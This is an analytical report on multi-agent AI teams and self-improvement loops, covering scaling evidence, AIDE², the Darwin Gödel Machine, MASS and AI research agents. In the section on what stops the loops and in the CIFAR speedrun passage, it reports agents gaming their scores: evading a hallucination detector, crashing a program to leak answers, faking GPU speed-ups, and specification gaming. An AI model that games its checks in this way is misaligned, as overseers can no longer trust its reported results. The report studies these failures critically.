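Some of the other gains come from note-keeping rather than teamwork. Four agents scored 38.0% on BrowseComp-Plus without the store, 46.8% when each had a private one, and 55.1% when they shared one. About half of the improvement therefore came from letting each agent store its own findings, which would presumably help a single agent too. ScaleMAS's advantage over other teams was also smaller with a stronger model. With Claude-5-Sonnet and about 3.5 million tokens per question, eight ScaleMAS agents scored 79.8%, compared with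 73.0% for eight agents that debated and 72.0% for four that never communicated.

These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Every ScaleMAS agent could search the same documents, so an agent that ignored the others could still solve the problem. In *SILO-BENCH*, agents needed each other's data to succeed, and a plain shared file system was never the best of the three ways of communicating. The token budgets also differed, with Qi and colleagues using millions per question and Kim and colleagues allowing a few thousand for reasoning. The two counts don't measure quite the same thing, but messages are bound to leave less room for reasoning when tokens are scarce.

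ScaleMAS supports the strong version of the claim because it improves teams of fixed models through scaffolding alone. The main gap in the evidence is that Qi and colleagues compare it with other teams at equal computation, but not with one agent that keeps working until it has used as many tokens as the team.

They don't train agents to use the store, but leave that for future work. Most training rewards a model for its own answers, and *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) asks whether such methods produce agents that can collaborate flexibly, without communication rules fixed in advance. Developers could instead reward whole teams for correct answers, but that doesn't show which agent's message helped. The Conductor's developers avoided this problem by training only the orchestrator. If developers train models to coordinate copies of themselves, as Epoch AI predicts, teams may waste much less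 effort, but that would be evidence for the weak version of the claim.

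## What larger numbers of agents add

Adding agents can make a team faster without making it more capable. If a company wants to convert 1,000 separate spreadsheets to a new format, a thousand agents could finish in the time one agent needs for one spreadsheet, but one agent could eventually convert them all. If a mathematician wants a proof that everyone so far has failed to find, a thousand agents help only if they find an idea that a smaller group would have missed. Speed may be all an employer wants, but a team of fixed models that has to make discoveries also needs the extra agents to make it more capable.

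### Kinds of returns

If a team's output grows in proportion to $N^\beta$, where $N$ is the number of agents, then doubling the output takes $2^{1/\beta}$ times as many agents:

| Exponent $\beta$ | Agents needed to double output | Output of 1,000 agents compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times as many | 32 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times as many | 4 times |
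| 0.1 | 1,024 times as many | 2 times |

Logarithmic returns eventually fall behind all of these. Each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, so a team that went from 40% to 45% by growing tenfold must grow tenfold again to reach 50%. With saturating returns, the gains shrink as performance approaches a ceiling, which happens when the members of a voting team share the same misconceptions.

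The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam sets out a similar ladder in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a review from October 2026. He concludes that extra agents are useful for speed and much less useful for solving harder problems, where the best evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. Forecasts of rapid self-improvement assume far more. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many AI researchers write twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. (A month earlier, Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, had estimated that the self-improvement loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.)

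Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like. One of his charts compares the curves for up to 100 agents, and the next extends them to a billion. Curves that look alike at 100 agents can be very far apart at a billion.

Test scores are also an imperfect measure of ability, because they can't go above 100% and the tasks a team has yet to solve are usually the hardest ones. A flattening curve may therefore mean that extra agents add little, or that each further point takes much more ability than the last.

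### Getting there sooner

Few experiments with current models cover a wide range of team sizes. OpenAI published results for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents on BrowseComp and a security benchmark. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) fits curves to these results but warns that they don't establish a scaling law.

Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of up to 100 agents. The newsletter Understanding AI reports in *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* that the biggest improvement came with the increase from one agent to ten. After two hours, the team of 100 was far ahead of the teams of 10 and 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

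In the largest experiment, from Microsoft Research's *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), up to 1,024 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol tried to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. Each agent read what the others were doing, claimed a piece of work, checked its result and merged it into a shared code base, with no orchestrator. Each team had six hours and was scored on the share of tests its program passed.

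On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, the average score was 19.3% with one agent, 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. The score therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents raised to the power of 0.08. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Each doubling of the team added an average of 2.4 points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that, so the returns were slightly worse than logarithmic.

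The teams were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% after half an hour, while a single agent was still below 30% after two hours. Zhan and colleagues present the result as a gain in both speed and quality, but with a six-hour limit, the two can't be separated. A single agent given a week might also have reached 55%, in which case the thousand agents saved time without adding any ability.

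Economists describe the gain in speed with a parameter $\lambda$, where $N$ workers finish a job $N^\lambda$ times as fast as one. Understanding AI reports that Ord estimates $\lambda$ to be between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten times as many agents would then finish between 3.2 and 5 times as fast and use two to three times as much computation in total. Economists find similar gains for teams of people. These gains are also much larger than an exponent of 0.08 would give, which fits Naam's view that adding agents improves speed more than the final result.

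### More attempts at the same problem

The simplest way to use many agents is to have them all attempt the same problem separately. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A verifier still has to recognise the right answer, and if $p$ is zero, no number of attempts helps.

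*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024) is the classic demonstration that a model can solve more problems when given more attempts. An open model fixed 15.9% of a set of software bugs with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it produced at least one working fix for 56%, and a test suite can pick out the working fix. On mathematics problems, where no such check was available, the share with a right answer somewhere among the attempts kept rising, but the accuracy of methods for choosing an answer, such as majority voting, levelled off after a few hundred attempts.

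Later work on voting explains why. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that the gain from each extra copy of a model quickly fell towards zero, and that two different agents did as well as 16 identical ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to predict from a small trial how quickly the gains will shrink. It estimates an exponent for how much independent evidence each new agent adds. If the exponent is about zero, adding agents leads to the kind of ceiling described earlier for correlated votes.

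Discussion between agents can make answers worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy rose with team size and then fell, while the number of tokens grew with the square of the team size. On logic and abstract algebra, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was about 27% lower with eight agents than with one. However, that model is old, and newer ones handle messages from other agents better.

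### Problems that separate attempts don't solve

To show that teamwork adds ability, a team of agents should beat both a single agent and the best result from the same number of agents working separately.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) makes this comparison on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Three agents that could talk to each other did as well as about 13 separate ones, and five did as well as about 33. On one game, no lone agent succeeded in 64 trials, but teams of five succeeded in 65% of theirs. Luck is unlikely to explain this gap. After 64 failures, the highest plausible success rate for a lone agent is about 4.6%, and even at that rate, at least one of five separate agents would succeed only 21% of the time.

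This is probably the best evidence that adding agents does more than speed up the work. But the teams were small, and games give players constant feedback. According to Understanding AI, a paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley found that teams helped most on long tasks where agents can check their progress.

Adding more agents to a team doesn't always improve its results. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares different ways of using 100 agents. On all four tasks that used a single large team, the score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100's result by 8% to 30%. On two of the four tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

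The small teams also beat separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, by 27% on average. They helped most where lone agents rarely succeeded. On a task that involved formalising a mathematical theorem, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. Small teams may do better because their agents can build on each other's partial results, while keeping the teams separate stops one bad idea from spreading to everyone. The method still needs a reliable score to pick the best team, so it would be harder to use on work that lacks one, such as a market report.

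Qi and colleagues' shared store, covered in the previous section, is a partial exception, because on one of its two tasks one large team kept improving as it grew to 128 agents.

A perfect verifier doesn't guarantee progress either. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) describes an orchestrator that used 141 subagents on 12 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The proof checker Rocq tested every proof. The agents solved four problems in under two hours and seven in just over five. Then the orchestrator put at least 82 subagents on one of the remaining problems and 91 on another, so some must have worked on both. Rocq could confirm a correct proof, but the subagents were copies of one model and kept having similar ideas, so many of them attacked the same difficulty in much the same way.

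Giving agents more time can lead to the same problem. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat one by 21% on a programming-contest problem, but improved by only 1.2% over the second half of their budget. On another problem, a team whose agents periodically discarded their working history finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs. An agent's record of its past attempts may therefore keep it from trying other approaches.

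### Sixteen agents and a compiler

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a much larger project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks, for just under $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and passed about 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

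Carlini didn't write the compiler's code, but he designed the tests and the environment that kept the agents on track. While many tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, which made them no better than one agent. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, so that each agent could look for errors in a different part. The agents could work in parallel again because a person had found a way to divide the problem and a correct compiler already existed to check against.

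The compiler still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's output with every optimisation switched off. Carlini reports no run with fewer agents, but he does compare models. Opus 4.5, the previous version, could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but not one that could handle large real programs, as the newer model did.

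### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. According to The Brighter Side's *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, the proof constructs a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. It forms a vortex that shrinks and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite.

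About 10,000 agents, all running an unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that they exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the output alone would cost $1.3 million.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers guided the agents by choosing which version of the problem each group received, moving agents between problems and passing insights from one group to another. The researchers started the project after hearing rumours that two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had solved a related problem.

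The verifier was Lean, a proof checker with its own programming language. Another AI model spent 17 hours translating the argument into that language. When OpenAI made its announcement, nobody outside the company had verified the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had not accepted it.

Nobody knows whether the project needed 10,000 agents, because OpenAI never tried it with a single agent. Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, has said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, and that the company hadn't checked because such runs are expensive. The closest thing to a smaller trial is a group of nearly 100 agents that settled a related but easier question about the Euler equations in about 50 hours.

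If Ord's range for $\lambda$ held for 10,000 agents and for this model, one agent would have needed between one and six years to do the same work. This estimate assumes that a lone agent could have found the proof at all, which is disputed. Brown gives most of the credit to the model, saying in an interview quoted by Understanding AI, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." OpenAI has an interest in praising its model, but Brown was also playing down multi-agent work, his own speciality.

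He adds that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and that messages from other agents distracted them. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in groups, with tools for sending messages. Both the model's ability and its skill at working with other agents therefore came at least partly from training, so the proof is better evidence for the weak version of the claim than for the strong one.

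### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had worked on with Claude for about six weeks. The hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is often called the most famous problem in mathematics. The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

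The Riemann proof has had much more outside checking than OpenAI's proof had in September. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could read. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that they compiled all 175,187 files, ran several independent checkers, and confirmed that the proof used no extra assumptions and that its final statement matched the original hypothesis. A proof checker alone can't confirm that the statement matches. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

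Understanding the proof will take longer. Alpöge says he doesn't yet follow all of it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award him the prize, whose rules were written before AI was used this way.

Alpöge's contribution was considerable. In his announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to apply them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker result had mostly combined familiar ideas, but his first impression was that the new proof was different. If he is right, a model helped by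 one expert produced the kind of new idea that dozens of subagents failed to find on the Putnam problems.

The proof provides little evidence about large teams, because Alpöge describes a collaboration between himself and Claude and doesn't attribute it to a swarm of agents. It also doesn't show what older models could do with better organisation, because he used an internal version of Claude, just as OpenAI used an unreleased model for Navier–Stokes. Testing the strong version of the claim would require giving thousands of copies of an older model the same problem, guidance and proof checker.

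## Agents that rewrite their own scaffolding

People designed most of the scaffolding in the systems described so far. Land spent months on his puzzle solver, and Carlini had to work out how 16 agents could share the compiler work. If agents could do this design work themselves, a model might keep improving its own results without further training. Experiments that try this test the strong version most directly.

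### The loop

The systems all work in roughly the same way. For example, to improve an agent that fixes software bugs, an *improver*, usually another agent, reads the bug-fixing agent's code and records of its failures, then proposes a change, such as a better tool for editing files. Software runs the changed agent on a set of test bugs and scores it. If the changed agent beats the best score so far, it replaces the old version. Otherwise, the software discards it. Then the improver proposes another change.

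A loop like this can make an agent much better at fixing bugs without being recursive, since the improver may be no more skilled in round 50 than in round 1. But researchers use "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that the term now covers loops that improve something outside a frozen model, such as its prompts, tools or memory.

A rising score is not enough to show whether the improver has got better, because the agent and the improver often change together, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) point out in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Gains may shrink because the agent is nearing the maximum score on its test, even while the improver gets better, or grow because an unchanged improver is now working on an agent that is easier to improve. Chen and colleagues recommend a *swap test*, which gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting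 agent and budget, then compares the agents they produce.

### From proofs to experiments

The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so newer systems make the change and see whether the score goes up.

STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer), from 2023, was an early attempt to build a language-model system that rewrites its own scaffolding. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) as a system that rewrites its improver scaffold, the code that does the improving. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) widened the search to an agent's whole design, but kept the search procedure separate from the agents it designed, so it could not improve the procedure itself.

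*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) treats self-improvement as a coding task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing its own program. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly picks one as a parent. The parent reads its own code and failure logs and writes a modified version, which the system tests on programming benchmarks. If the new agent works, it joins the archive even if its score is mediocre, because weak agents sometimes have strong descendants.

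The Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI teach itself?"), reports that agents that rewrote their own scaffolding raised their score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another programming benchmark. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools, ways to manage long contexts, and a routine that generates several solutions and compares them. Some of the SWE-bench gain may be luck, because the same benchmark guided the search for better scaffolding.

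As a control, the researchers also ran the system with the modifying agent frozen, and it reached 39.0%. So 19 of the 30 points gained did not depend on the modifying agent improving. The other 11 suggest that later versions were better at making changes, but the two runs passed through different agents, so the frozen modifying agent may have had worse ones to work on.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also couldn't change how it maintained its archive or chose parents. Later systems loosened this restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that one of them, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure that makes the modifications. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of work, instead guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform.

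### Eight days of rewriting

In July 2026, the start-up Weco announced AIDE², which applies the loop to an agent that does AI research. Srikanth and colleagues at Weco published the full account in September.

AIDE² has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of a model it has to train, and revises the program until it has used up a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The research agent can see a public score, but the outer loop keeps a rewrite only if the programs the rewritten agent produces do better on private data. The research agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent on Claude Opus 4.7, and neither model changed during the run.

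The loop started with a stripped-down version of AIDE, Weco's original research agent. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop kept seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years.

The rewrites changed two main things:

- **Search.** The original agent always refined its highest-scoring program. The final one divides its attempts among five strategies, from conservative changes to aggressive rewrites, and favours those that have worked well. Every five steps, it also tries a different strategy on the best program so far.
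- **Memory.** The original put its full history into the prompts that drafted and improved programs. The final one uses a short summary and adds recent error messages when at least 15% of its attempts fail. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks.

Not every addition was useful. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a program that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on the test runs, it never changed which program the agent chose.

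They then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. ALE-Bench uses programming-contest problems, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench uses research code. WeatherBench 2 asks the agent to improve a weather-forecasting program, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. Higher scores are better:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 (final) | Weco's production agent |
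|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent did better than the starting agent on all four benchmarks, so the gains were not just a product of the selection tasks. The evidence that it beat the production agent is weaker. The differences on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are roughly within the margin of error, and the weather result comes from three runs of a single task. The clearest win is on ALE-Bench, but the production agent scored no better there than the stripped-down one, so the win is little evidence that the final agent improves on two years of engineering. ALE-Bench was also the only benchmark with a clear improvement after step 47.

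The best support for the strong version is that, at $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench with the final agent, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting agent. On this test, rewriting the scaffolding raised the score more than switching to the more expensive model did. On MLE-Bench, however, the new scaffolding did not clearly improve Fable 5's results. The starting agent also had a serious defect, since 48 of the ALE-Bench runs at this budget ended early when its prompts outgrew the model's context. The production agent never had this problem, so Weco's engineers already knew part of what the loop found.

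### Whether the improver improved

Weco's own production agent did the rewriting in the eight-day run. Comparing eight days with two years is therefore misleading, because the run depended on what the engineers had built in those two years. The improved research agents never rewrote anything during the run, so it didn't test whether they were better at making improvements.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately, in what they call the *ignition test*. They gave the outer-loop job to the agent from step 47 and to the production agent. Both started by rewriting the same research agent, and each did three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the production agent took about 40, but the runs varied so much that they call the result inconclusive.

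Weco's claim about AIDE² is correspondingly modest. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the company distinguishes four levels of self-improvement:

- **Level 0:** AI can run the loop, but people make improvements faster.
- **Level 1:** The loop is better value than human research and development.
- **Level 2:** The improved agent is a better improver.
- **Level 3:** Progress keeps speeding up on the same budget.

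Weco claims only Level 1. By the definition used here, recursive self-improvement begins at Level 2.

### Loops that also change the weights

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called MASS that alternates between rewriting instructions and training. It starts with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model. In the first phase, the weights stay fixed and the model writes instructions for a team of its own copies, specifying each copy's role, the order in which they work and what each must report. It runs the team on a research task, such as testing a trading strategy, compares the result with the best so far, and revises the instructions.

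In the second phase, the best team for each of eight tasks does the task 18 times. The model ranks the results, and Lee and colleagues fine-tune it on records of the best runs, with the team instructions removed from the main prompt. The trained model then starts the next cycle.

After two cycles, the model's scores rose on two tests of research skills, from about 29% to 32% on ScienceAgentBench and from 1.58 to 2.40 on MLR-Bench. On DSBench, a test of data analysis, the gain was within the margin of error, and on Terminal-Bench the score fell slightly, from 37.3% to 35.2%. On three research tasks kept out of training, stronger models acting as judges rated the trained model's work above the original's in 69.9% of comparisons, excluding ties.

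These gains support only the weak version of the claim. Lee and colleagues ran all versions of the model in the same scaffolding and without the optimised instructions, so the differences come from the weights. The trained model had also learned to delegate, passing work to a subagent in 87 of 110 runs, compared with 1 of 110 for the original.

MASS offers some evidence of a better improver. The original model did better in 64% of comparisons when it followed team instructions written by the model from the first cycle instead of its own. This resembles a swap test and suggests that training improved the model's ability to design teams, even though the training examples only showed it solving tasks.

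The phase with fixed weights also had some success. On 11 of 12 tasks, the original model needed at most 20 rounds to find a team whose work beat the model's solo work in all six of the judges' comparisons. But a much worse round could follow a good one, and 20 rounds gave the model many chances to find a winning team by luck. The teams also produced about 2.4 times as many tokens as a single agent.

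An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement's *SIA* (2026) describes another system that updates both scaffolding and weights, and reports that combining the two produces gains that neither achieves alone. If that holds up, a system with fixed weights can achieve only part of the available improvement.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses fixed models to speed up the training of later ones. Two Gemini models propose changes to a program, software scores the results, and an evolutionary search keeps the best. One of its programs made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster and, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, cut total training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve can do this without changing its own weights, but it benefits only when Google trains a new Gemini and puts it into the system, so the loop counts as the weak version. The saving is also small. If the computation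 needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the field gains 1% about every three days.

### What stops the loops

**A flawed score.** A self-improvement loop optimizes whatever its score measures, so the score can rise without the agent getting better at its task. When the Darwin Gödel Machine was told to reduce hallucinations, or made-up claims, it sometimes got around the detector instead of making the answers more accurate. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that wrote a program designed to crash, because the error messages revealed the answers. Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy stayed the same.

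AIDE² gives some reason for optimism here. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up small programs for graphics processors, then checked whether the speed-up survived when the programs were used in training a real model. They counted a case as cheating if less than half of the speed-up survived or the program crashed. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the production agent. (The July announcement gave 63% and 34%, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026).) There were only 38 cases, and the final agent still cheated in nearly a third of them.

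**Luck and overfitting.** A loop that tries many changes will accept some that only looked good by chance. Suppose that none of the changes makes any difference and that the scores vary only by luck. The second version tested then has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a new record, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. With a starting agent and 99 rewrites, Chen and colleagues calculate that the expected number of accepted changes is

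$$\sum_{i=2}^{100} \frac{1}{i} \approx 4.2.$$

Weco ran its full experiment three times, and the loop accepted seven, two and four rewrites, an average of 4.3. Many real rewrites make an agent worse, so luck alone would probably produce fewer than 4.2. Even so, the number of accepted rewrites is very weak evidence of progress. Results on unseen benchmarks are much better evidence, but Srikanth and colleagues report them only for the run that accepted seven rewrites.

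Private scoring catches some false gains. About a quarter of the AIDE² rewrites that the loop scored and rejected had beaten the current best on the public score. But the private score gradually becomes less reliable too, because every rewrite scored is another chance for a lucky result. Chen and colleagues report that REUSE, a stricter rule for accepting changes, cut the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero in one set of experiments.

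The improver can only try changes that its fixed model can propose. Srikanth and colleagues matched many of the rejected rewrites to established techniques, including genetic algorithms, restart rules and majority voting. The successful search policy also relies on a standard formula from 2002. Applying known methods well is useful, but a loop that depends on them may improve more slowly once it has tried those that suit the problem.

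Lee and colleagues looked for this bottleneck by replacing parts of their system with GPT-5.5, a stronger model. GPT-5.5 helped less when it only judged the teams' work than when it also rewrote the instructions. They conclude that the ability to propose good changes limits the loop's speed more than the ability to judge them does. The ability to propose changes may not limit what the loop can achieve, since the weaker model eventually found good teams for nearly every task.

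**Gains may not transfer.** Scaffolding that suits one kind of task may be useless for another, as the Duke harness was on one of its two ARC-AGI-3 games. AIDE²'s gains transferred well, perhaps because its selection tasks came from three different fields. But all its tasks had a numerical score, and its final agent specializes in raising such scores. The experiment doesn't show that the same rewrites would help an agent write a market report.

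### The evidence across the field

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey that has not been peer reviewed, Wen and colleagues conclude that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. They find no proof yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

The AIDE² results on unseen benchmarks support the first part of this verdict. The evidence that systems get better at making improvements is weaker, at least for fixed models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's control doesn't isolate the improver, the ignition test ended in a near-tie, and the gain in MASS came from training. The verdict on acceleration is consistent with Weco's account, since the company doesn't claim Level 3.

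Chen and colleagues found the same weakness when they examined 114 studies of self-improving systems. Ninety of the studies describe their own system as recursive self-improvement. Of those 90, 60% tested the result on tasks not used to select changes, but only 22% checked the results of at least two complete runs of the loop. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point on the same budget.

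An AI assistant did most of the initial coding for this audit, and it made many mistakes. When it disagreed with a human coder on a sample of 30 studies, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. In that sample, the two percentages were even lower, at 45% and 14%. The count of four is more reliable, because an independent coder checked every study that claimed a better improver.

Such tests are probably rare partly because they are expensive. Srikanth and colleagues used six runs of 50 steps for the ignition test and still couldn't tell which improver was better. They write that a decisive comparison would be prohibitively expensive, because they would need to do more runs and test the final agent from each on a full set of unseen benchmarks.

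## Agents that carry out AI research

The loops in the last section all began with a score to raise. In AI research, someone first has to choose a question, then design experiments that could answer it, write the code, run the jobs, interpret the results and decide what to train next. The strong version of the claim is true only if existing models can do all these stages, including those that no program can score.

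### Research with a score

The evidence is strongest where a program can measure success. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as they can on eight graphics processors. They change the network's design, speed up low-level code, or improve the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Some of these ideas are used outside the contest. The Muon optimizer, for example, has been used to train large models such as Kimi K2. By April 2026, according to METR (2026), the contest had credited AI agents with four recent contributions. METR warns that the relevant ideas may have been in a model's training data, in which case the model is recalling them rather than discovering them.

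A similar contest shows how much depends on the model. The aim is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, in the least time. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving three models the same simple agent loop and up to 100 million tokens for each of five runs. With this loop, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record of 1.98 seconds, so the experimenters let them start from an older program that took 2.59 seconds. According to the post's title, Claude Fable 5 led both in the contest and in specification gaming, which means meeting the wording of a test while defeating its purpose, so its lead in the contest calls for some caution.

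*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists other scored tasks on which agents have beaten people. One is to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. On this task, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, a group of agents working in parallel, did better than human researchers in a limited comparison. A program scored each trained model, so the agents could try many ideas and keep the ones that worked.

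### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test research that has no such score. Submitting AI-written papers to a conference is a poor test because reviewers are unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those that were accepted.

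In a *shadow evaluation*, researchers give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the result, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far developers can control them. The other, from a group at the University of Toronto, was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tables of data receives data of an unexpected kind. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, graphics processors, access to the open web and $3,000 to spend on model use. It could start subagents, and it had three outside AI reviewing tools and a reviewer subagent that saw only the finished paper. This was a generous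 version of the scaffolding that advocates of teams recommend.

The authors rejected both papers, giving them overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' performance varied widely from stage to stage.

People chose the question, which was the first stage, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents can find a question worth asking. The agents then reviewed the literature well and proposed reasonable hypotheses. Both sets of authors noticed that these hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

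The problems began with experimental design. The agents tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and abandoned a hypothesis when the first results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after 5. The agent working on the detector tried six approaches in its first 14 hours and rejected them all. With more than 100 hours left, it started writing a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, objected that the failure of a few signals is no evidence that every signal would fail.

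The agents did all the coding and ran all the jobs. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found the cause and fixed it. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script that reproduced every result. People patched one bug in the agent software, but otherwise they helped with the engineering only by doing things like setting up accounts. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their coauthors for predictions beforehand. Of the 11 who answered this question, 9 wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

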